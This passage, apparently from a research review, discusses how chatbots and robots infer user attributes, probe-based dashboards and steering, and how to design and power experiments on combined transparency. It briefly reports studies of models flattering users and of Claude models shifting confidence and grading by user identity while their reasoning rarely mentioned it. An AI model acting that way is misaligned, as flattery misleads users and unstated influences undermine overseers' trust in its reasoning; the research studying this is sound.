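The weights of a probe also give a direction in which to push the activations. To make the model treat the user as an adult, the software adds a multiple of w to h while the model writes its answer. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for this purpose, leaving out the added sentence because it does not occur in a normal conversation. They asked the chatbot questions whose answers might depend on the user, changed one attribute, and had another language model judge which answer suited which kind of user. The answers usually changed as expected.

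This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the direction can influence what the chatbot writes. It does not prove that the model uses the same direction when nobody interferes.

The controls can also have side effects. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained software to compress a model's activations into 128 numbers and write them into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. They adjusted the software until the copy gave the same answers as the original to multiple-choice questions about the user. For example, changing the assumed income from middle to low moved the model's travel suggestions towards cheaper options.

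In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the full activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. But the edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average, so a user who moves the income slider may unintentionally change the education or political views that the model assumes.

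### What users thought of the dashboard

Nineteen people tried three versions of the chatbot: one without a dashboard, one that displayed the estimates, and one that also let them change the estimates. They asked for help choosing an outfit for a party, planning a trip and designing an exercise routine. Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the participants, and compared the estimates with what they reported about themselves.

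Participants liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control with the dashboard. It also helped them notice biased answers, because they could change an attribute and compare the results. Some were uncomfortable that the chatbot was profiling them at all, or disliked being misjudged. The chatbot's openness made some participants trust it more, while wrong estimates and stereotyped answers made others trust it less.

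Participants may have been right to lose trust after a stereotyped answer, but the study cannot show whether their trust became better calibrated, because it did not rate the quality of the chatbot's advice. It also did not measure team performance. Asking for outfit advice is a weak case of teamwork, since the user can ignore the answer. With only 19 participants, the study is more useful for showing how people can react than for estimating how often they do. A larger randomised study, *Multi Turn Neural Transparency*, had 246 participants, but its display showed the chatbot's own personality traits rather than its inferences about the user.

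The sense of control is hard to attribute to disclosure alone, because the version with sliders gave users actual control. A user might feel just as much in control if she could set her age and income in a menu without seeing what the model had inferred.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied disclosure without such controls. They gave 18 regular ChatGPT users a tool that drew inferences from their chat histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. A request for help with a sick-leave email could lead to an inference about pressure at work. Participants reacted to the 215 inferences with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one that made them uncomfortable.

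Participants were uncomfortable for two reasons. Some inferences were wrong or distorted, and participants wanted to correct or remove them. Others were accurate, but participants thought the system had no need to know them. A slider for correcting estimates addresses only the first problem. Participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them.

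Monteiro and colleagues generated these inferences with separate software, so the inferences show what a language model could conclude from someone's chats. ChatGPT may never have used them in its answers.

### The model's estimate or the user's wording?

A probe can tell users' age groups apart even if the model has not drawn any conclusion about age. If older users in the training conversations mention grandchildren and children mention homework, the activations will reflect those words, which can be enough for the probe to separate the groups.

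Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with two other scores. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the attribute, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a word-based classifier identifies the user's age group 90% of the time, the probe 92% and the best possible predictor 96%. The probe has then covered only a third of the gap between the classifier and the best possible predictor. Garg reanalysed four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. High probe accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a chatbot has a user model. The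 steering results are separate evidence that the dashboard's chatbot has something like one.

Another weakness is the artificial training data. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user, and another on real conversations. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and weight common and rare categories equally.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
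|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explicit cues | Real conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Real conversations | Real conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Real conversations | Explicit cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Probes that were almost perfect on artificial prompts did poorly on real ones. The role-played conversations behind the dashboard fall between the two, so this result gives reason to doubt the dashboard's accuracy but does not test it directly.

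When a conversation reveals little about the user, a display may show only the model's default assumptions. Holmov and colleagues found that all three models assumed a male, European, middle-income user by default, though the probes' confidence in these traits was fairly low. By contrast, in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama models for a story about the user, and the main character was almost always female. A model's assumption about gender can depend on its task, which a single label on a dashboard would hide.

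### Asking the chatbot instead

Asking the chatbot to write down what it has inferred would be simpler than using probes, but Chen and colleagues found the probes more accurate. That result depends on the model and the question. A report can also describe the user correctly without describing what the model has assumed about them. Conversely, if the chatbot treats a woman as a man, a report of "male" is wrong about her but correctly describes the assumption behind its answers, and she needs to see it to correct that assumption.

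Choi and colleagues therefore tested whether a readout matches the model's behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a Wikipedia-style summary or an obituary of the user, then had another model identify the gender Llama had assumed, which they call the "revealed belief". They also trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

On real conversations with people who had reported their gender, the decoder identified gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for direct questions. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time. The researchers could not find suitable test questions for the other attributes, or for a larger Llama model, because the questions they tried biased the answers. A later decoder from the same group, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also answers questions about what a model has inferred about its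 user.

Written reports did better in a test of what models assume users want, such as reassurance or information, rather than of what they infer about demographics. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) showed human raters the assumptions a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth. Raters picked the best one and rated its accuracy. Their picks from GPT-4o's lists averaged 4.3 out of 5. Raters chose the top-ranked assumption more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

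Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on these written assumptions and used them to steer the models, which made the answers less flattering. This suggests that the written assumptions corresponded to something in the activations that affects behaviour. The probe for the assumption that the user wants objectivity had the opposite effect to the one expected.

A written account can also leave out what matters most. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models who the user was and set tasks in which this should have made no difference. When the user was said to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded other answers lower. Yet the models' reasoning, which the researchers could read only in summary, mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials.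 Some other models mentioned it far more often, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%.

Claude could describe many of these users when asked directly. In one test, it recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous ones. So a user who asks "What do you know about me?" may get a good answer without learning that her identity has changed the chatbot's replies.

An account of what a chatbot infers about a user can be wrong even when it is read from the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions can reveal the gender or occupation a model has inferred for a user, without a fixed list of categories.

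The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They suggested that the model had inferred from weak evidence that the user was a native Russian speaker, and the researchers traced the behavior to faulty training data. But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several points in the text.

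The two approaches are also not fully independent. Holmov and Cheng both trained their probes on a model's answers to questions about the user, so the probes are likely to miss anything those answers consistently leave out. Checking a readout against behaviour, as Choi and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem.

### Agents that work alongside people

A chatbot with a dashboard advises someone who then acts alone, but in shared work an agent's estimate of its partner could affect what both do next. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) notes that many current language-model agents follow instructions and do not actively infer a partner's changing intentions, so they have little to disclose about that partner.

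Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that does make such inferences. Sixty-eight people each made burgers with it in a cooking game where each partner's work depended on the other's. The agent inferred what the person was trying to do from their past actions and messages, and adjusted its own actions. The researchers turned this ability on or off and varied who could send messages.

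The ability had no significant effect on team performance, but people understood the agent better and felt more understood. They based these judgments mostly on its actions and tended to overlook messages, which were a burden in a fast game. Teams did worst when both sides could send messages, a drawback similar to that of answering the robot's questions in Lakhmani's experiment.

Zhang and colleagues varied whether the agent formed an estimate of its partner, but not whether it shared that estimate with her. Their results suggest that an agent can make someone feel understood by acting on a good estimate, without reporting it. For example, a packer who finds the right box waiting at her bench may not need the robot to tell her that it expected her to want that box.

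*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that shows people how much they contributed to work shared with an AI. Ten people planned a trip with a language model, then used the tool to see to what extent the plan's goals came from the AI. This information belongs to Lyons's teamwork model, although it covers who did what rather than who is responsible for what. Someone who learns that the AI set most of the goals might make more of the decisions themselves next time. Participants saw the analysis only after the plan was finished, so the study recorded their reflections but could not test whether the information would have improved the plan.

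## How to test whether the two kinds of transparency interact

The factory experiment independently varied a robot's caveat about itself and a report on a colleague's workload, but the published comparisons were between conditions that differed in both. Lakhmani's study had no condition in which the search robot disclosed nothing about itself. An experimenter could avoid both problems by comparing four conditions, in which a robot discloses something about itself, something about the person, both or neither.

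### Four versions of one request

Participants could play the packer, so that the robot reports on the person who decides. Every few minutes the robot asks for a hinge, and the packer accepts or refuses. The table gives one message for each condition.

| | Nothing about the packer | A report about the packer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the robot | "Please pass me a hinge. Hinges arrive in boxes of about twenty. Bench two is beside the loading door." | "Please pass me a hinge. Hinges arrive in boxes of about twenty. You seem to have time to spare." |
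| A disclosure about the robot | "Please pass me a hinge. I have not checked the main store. Bench two is beside the loading door." | "Please pass me a hinge. I have not checked the main store. You seem to have time to spare." |

Each message contains the request and two seven-word sentences, so every packer reads the same amount. The useless facts about boxes and benches could make the robot seem foolish, which would make the real disclosures look better than they are. An extra group that receives only the request would show whether this happens.

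The length of a message may have little effect on whether people agree with it. In an experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI system 77.3% of the time when it gave no reasoning, 81.3% when it gave brief reasoning and 81.7% when it gave extensive reasoning. A longer message could still slow a packer down, even if it does not change her answer.

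The wording should also be equally direct throughout. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Rau and others in which Chinese participants were more likely to accept a robot's suggestions when the robot phrased them indirectly, while German participants were less likely to.

The robot has to behave identically in all four conditions. It makes the same requests at the same moments, and a fixed share of them, say 60%, is sound. If it withheld requests whenever the packer was busy, that could affect her answers as much as its messages do.

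What the robot discloses about itself should vary from one request to the next, so that it is sometimes a reason to accept and sometimes a reason to refuse. Suppose that before half of its requests, the robot has checked the main store and found no hinges. Of those requests, 80% are sound, compared with 40% of the others. A packer who accepts every request will be right 60% of the time, while one who accepts only when the robot reports having checked will be right 70% of the time.

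### A report that is sometimes wrong

The experimenter also needs to vary what the robot reports about the packer independently of whether the report is true. She can do this by controlling how many orders reach the packer's bench, so that the packer is sometimes busy and sometimes idle, and by having the robot occasionally misreport each state. If the robot's only mistakes were to call idle packers busy, the experimenter couldn't tell whether packers were reacting to the error or to the word "busy".

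The content of the report can change from request to request, but its accuracy should differ between groups of people, because a packer who has caught the robot misjudging her may discount its later reports even when they are right. For example, the robot could judge people correctly 95% of the time in one group and 70% of the time in another.

The interaction could reverse depending on whether the robot's report about the packer is accurate, because she may use that report to judge its statement about the store, as a pilot might use a workload estimate to judge a threat warning. An accurate report would then make the statement more persuasive, and an inaccurate one would make it less so. Averaging across accurate and inaccurate reports could cancel these effects and make the interaction appear to be zero.

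Only two of the four conditions include a report about the packer, so testing both an accurate and an inaccurate robot takes six groups. The experimenter can calculate the interaction separately for each robot, using the same two groups without that report both times.

### Experiments that come close

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that only one of the 17 experiments in their review used Lyons's scheme, while eight used SAT. They also describe robot-of-human transparency as information that passes from the human to the machine, which is not what Lyons meant.

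In 2020, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues varied how much information a ground robot included in its text messages to a distant human supervisor. They also varied the messages' "team orientation" by having some use "We" statements to present the robot and the human as a team. More information had both benefits and drawbacks. The "We" statements did not help and may have done harm.

This looks like the required design, but the "We" statements hardly fit the definition of robot-of-human transparency given by Lyons, who co-wrote the paper. "We have reached the building" conveys the same fact as "I have reached the building". A message such as "I will search the north side and you have the south side" would belong to the teamwork model, because it specifies which work is the supervisor's. The results are therefore better evidence about friendly phrasing than about robot-of-human transparency. The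 abstract also doesn't report whether the two properties interacted. In addition, the more transparent messages contained more text.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) is a closer case, although it involved no robot. Participants guessed from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system that was right 70% of the time gave its own guess. One group also saw the AI's confidence, and another saw the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own chance of being right.

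To make that estimate, the researchers had each participant judge 20 cases alone. Software turned the answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new case, the software applied the rules to the ten most similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right, giving more weight to closer matches. In a separate test on 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with people's actual accuracy (0.48).

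Participants who saw both the AI's confidence and an estimate of themselves were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for those who saw only the AI's confidence (p = 0.078). The difference arose mainly because those who saw both figures agreed less often with wrong advice. Of the 59 people who saw the estimate of themselves, 19 followed whichever figure was higher, 15 ignored the figures and 14 doubted that software could judge their ability.

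In two more groups, the system used the estimate without displaying it. In one of them, whenever the system rated participants as more likely to be right, it asked them to decide before seeing its advice. This group reached 76.7%, so acting on the estimate worked about as well as disclosing it.

In the experiment, no participants saw the AI's advice alone, and none saw it with only the estimate of themselves. Like Lakhmani's experiment, it measures what a report on the human adds when the machine already discloses something about itself.

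Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested the other half of the design, robot-of-human transparency. In their game, 279 people each walked to one of several stations while a software "fetcher" guessed which one they were heading for and brought the right tool. Some people never saw its guesses, some always saw which stations it had not ruled out, and some could press a button to see this. No condition gave people separate information about the fetcher itself.

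The three groups took about the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and reported similar workload and satisfaction. Participants' comments suggest that the display changed how they played. About half of those who always saw the guesses described trying to steer the fetcher, while about a third of those who never saw them were confused by its behaviour. According to the abstract, sharing such guesses "fosters trust", but the researchers did not include a trust questionnaire.

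This result can't be combined with the one on guessing incomes to fill in the four conditions, because the tasks, people and measures all differed. The fetcher's display also involves both kinds of transparency, because it reports an inference about the person and explains why the fetcher is standing still.

In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange of explicit information*, San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025) varied how much a robot arm disclosed about the human working beside it. Twenty-four people built with blocks while the robot inferred from each person's gaze which block they wanted. At the lowest level, the robot confirmed its inference with a sound. At the middle level, it also showed the person the block it had identified. At the highest level, it asked the person to accept or reject its inference before it fetched a block. Participants preferred the middle level,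 but the highest level also gave them more control and more work, so their preference does not reflect disclosure alone.

Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested all four combinations of two displays. Eighteen students worked in pairs to direct nine robots, with information shown over the robots in the middle of the screen, in panels at the edges, in both places or in neither. Overall trust ranked highest with the edge panels alone, ahead of both displays together. This result does not show that the two kinds of transparency interfere with each other, because each display mixed information about the robots with information about the other operator. The ranks also give only the order of the conditions, while an interaction depends on the distances between them.

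Computer simulation cannot replace the experiment. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) varied robots' transparency, communication and two other factors in teams made up entirely of software. Interactions accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with 45% for the factors' separate effects. But simulated trust follows the modeller's rules, so a small interaction there is weak evidence of how a packer would respond.

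### Right and wrong acceptances

The experimenter should count acceptances of sound and unsound requests separately, so she must define a sound request before the experiment begins. A sensible rule is that a request is sound if accepting it lets the robot and packer together finish more orders on time, which she can calculate in a simulated warehouse.

The next table shows why measuring total compliance is not enough. In this invented example, packers receive 100 requests, 60 sound and 40 unsound, and accept 60 in every row. The last two rows show two possible results for the message with both disclosures.

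| What the robot discloses | Sound requests accepted | Unsound requests accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
| Only about itself | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Only about the packer | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Both, if they help each other | 50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Both, if they get in each other's way | 32 | 28 | 60 | 44 |

Neither disclosure affects total compliance, and the interaction on that measure is zero. For correct decisions, the interaction is 80 − 60 − 60 + 52 = +12 in the good case and 44 − 60 − 60 + 52 = −24 in the bad one.

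The bad case could easily arise in a warehouse, where the robot runs short of parts in the same rush that keeps the packer busy. Many of its justified requests therefore arrive when she has least time. A report that she is busy might distract her from the fact that the robot has checked the store, and she would refuse the requests she most needed to accept.

Total compliance can also make a harmful disclosure look like a success. In one phase of the experiment on AI reasoning, participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers had told them so. Seeing the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to about 81%.

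The experimenter should measure trust separately from compliance, because Pharmer and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the two. She could also record workload and how many orders the team finishes on time. She should name one main outcome in advance, because testing for an interaction on many measures makes it likely that one will appear by chance.

### Percentages or odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units. Suppose packers accept 80% of sound requests with neither disclosure and 90% with either one alone. There are several reasonable ways to predict the acceptance rate with both if the disclosures don't interact.

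| Rule for combining the effects | Predicted acceptance with both |
|---|---|
| Each adds 10 percentage points | 100% |
| Each multiplies acceptance by 1.125 | 101% |
| Each halves refusals | 95% |
| Each multiplies the odds by 2.25 | 95.3% |

In the last row, 80% acceptance is odds of 4 and 90% is odds of 9, so each disclosure multiplies the odds by 2.25. Two disclosures give odds of 20.25, which is 20.25 / 21.25, or 95.3% acceptance. The second row gives an impossible result, although it differs from the third only in using the ratio of acceptances instead of refusals.

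If packers accept 97% of sound requests with both disclosures, two arithmetically correct comparisons point to opposite conclusions. The result is 3 points below the rate predicted by adding percentages, which looks like interference, but above the rate predicted by equal odds ratios, which looks like reinforcement.

Predictions from adding percentages and from multiplying odds ratios differ most near 0% and 100%, so the experimenter should make the task hard enough to keep results away from those limits. Lakhmani's task was too easy for this. When acceptance starts at 50% and each disclosure alone raises it to 60%, the two predictions for both disclosures together are close, at 70% from adding percentages and 69.2% from multiplying odds ratios.

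Percentage points are usually the better choice for a warehouse, because they show how many extra good decisions are made per 100 requests. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models because models that use them never predict more than 100%. The experimenter should choose one beforehand and publish the percentages for all four conditions, so that readers can calculate the other.

Rescaling the outcome measure cannot remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. For example, the caveat about the store might raise the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70% when the robot reports nothing about the packer, but lower it from 75% to 65% when the robot does report on the packer.

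### How many people

Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. The main effect of a disclosure is its average effect across both settings of the other disclosure. Suppose four separate groups have n people each, and individual scores have a standard deviation of s. Each group's average score then has a variance of s²/n, which measures how much that average would vary by chance.

To find the main effect of the robot's disclosure about itself, the experimenter averages the two groups that received it and subtracts the average of the two that did not. Each group counts by half, so its variance counts by a quarter, and the four quarters add up to s²/n. The interaction is a difference between two differences. All four groups count in full, so the variance is 4s²/n. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

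standard error of a main effect = s / √n

standard error of the interaction = 2s / √n

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of people, so the experimenter needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half that size, she needs sixteen times as many.

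A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. With 128 people, or 32 in each group, the standard error of a main effect is 0.177 standard deviations, so the experiment has 80% power to detect a main effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

| Effect to detect with 80% power | People needed in four separate groups | People needed if everyone does all four conditions |
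|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.5 standard deviations | 128 | 16 |
| Interaction of 0.5 | 512 | 64 |
| Interaction of 0.25 | 2,048 | 256 |

An interaction of 0.5 is large. It could mean that the caveat improves decisions by half a standard deviation on its own but has no effect when the robot also reports on the packer. An experiment with 128 people would detect an interaction of this size only about 29% of the time, and an interaction of 0.25 about 11% of the time.

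By the same arithmetic, the experiment by Kox and colleagues, in which 82 people followed a four-legged robot, had at least 80% power to detect an interaction in a single trust rating only if the interaction was about 1.2 standard deviations or larger.

The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores in any two conditions. Each person contributes to all four averages, which cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Comparing people with themselves halves that number, and a higher correlation would reduce it further. Detecting the interaction still takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

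Testing the same people in more than one condition takes fewer participants, but they cannot forget what they have learned. A packer who discovers in one condition that the robot often skips the main store will remember this in the next, even if the robot no longer mentions it. Varying the order of the conditions distributes this effect across them but does not remove it. Separate groups are safer for testing disclosures about a robot's lasting limits and for comparing accurate and inaccurate reports. Testing whether the interaction changes by half a standard deviation with accuracy would take 128 people in each of the six groups, or 768 in all.

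Asking each packer for many decisions within one condition also helps, because it makes each person's score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the differences between people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested, in an analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people, whether the link between people's initial confidence and their adoption of an AI's answer depended on the type of support they received. The odds ratio for the interaction was 0.94, close to no effect, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so the data are compatible with a considerable interaction in either direction.

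The statistical analysis also has to test for the interaction. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes an experiment that varied a family healthcare robot's transparency and sociability across four conditions. Because the data did not suit the usual analysis, the researchers tested for any difference among the four groups and found none in trust. Such a test cannot separate an interaction from the two main effects.

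A result near zero is useful only if the experiment is large enough to rule out interactions that matter. If packers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, testing 512 people split into separate groups would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points on either side of the estimate. If the interval ran from −4 to +6, a designer could choose each disclosure on its own merits, provided that gaining or losing an extra 6 correct decisions per 100 requests would not change the choice.
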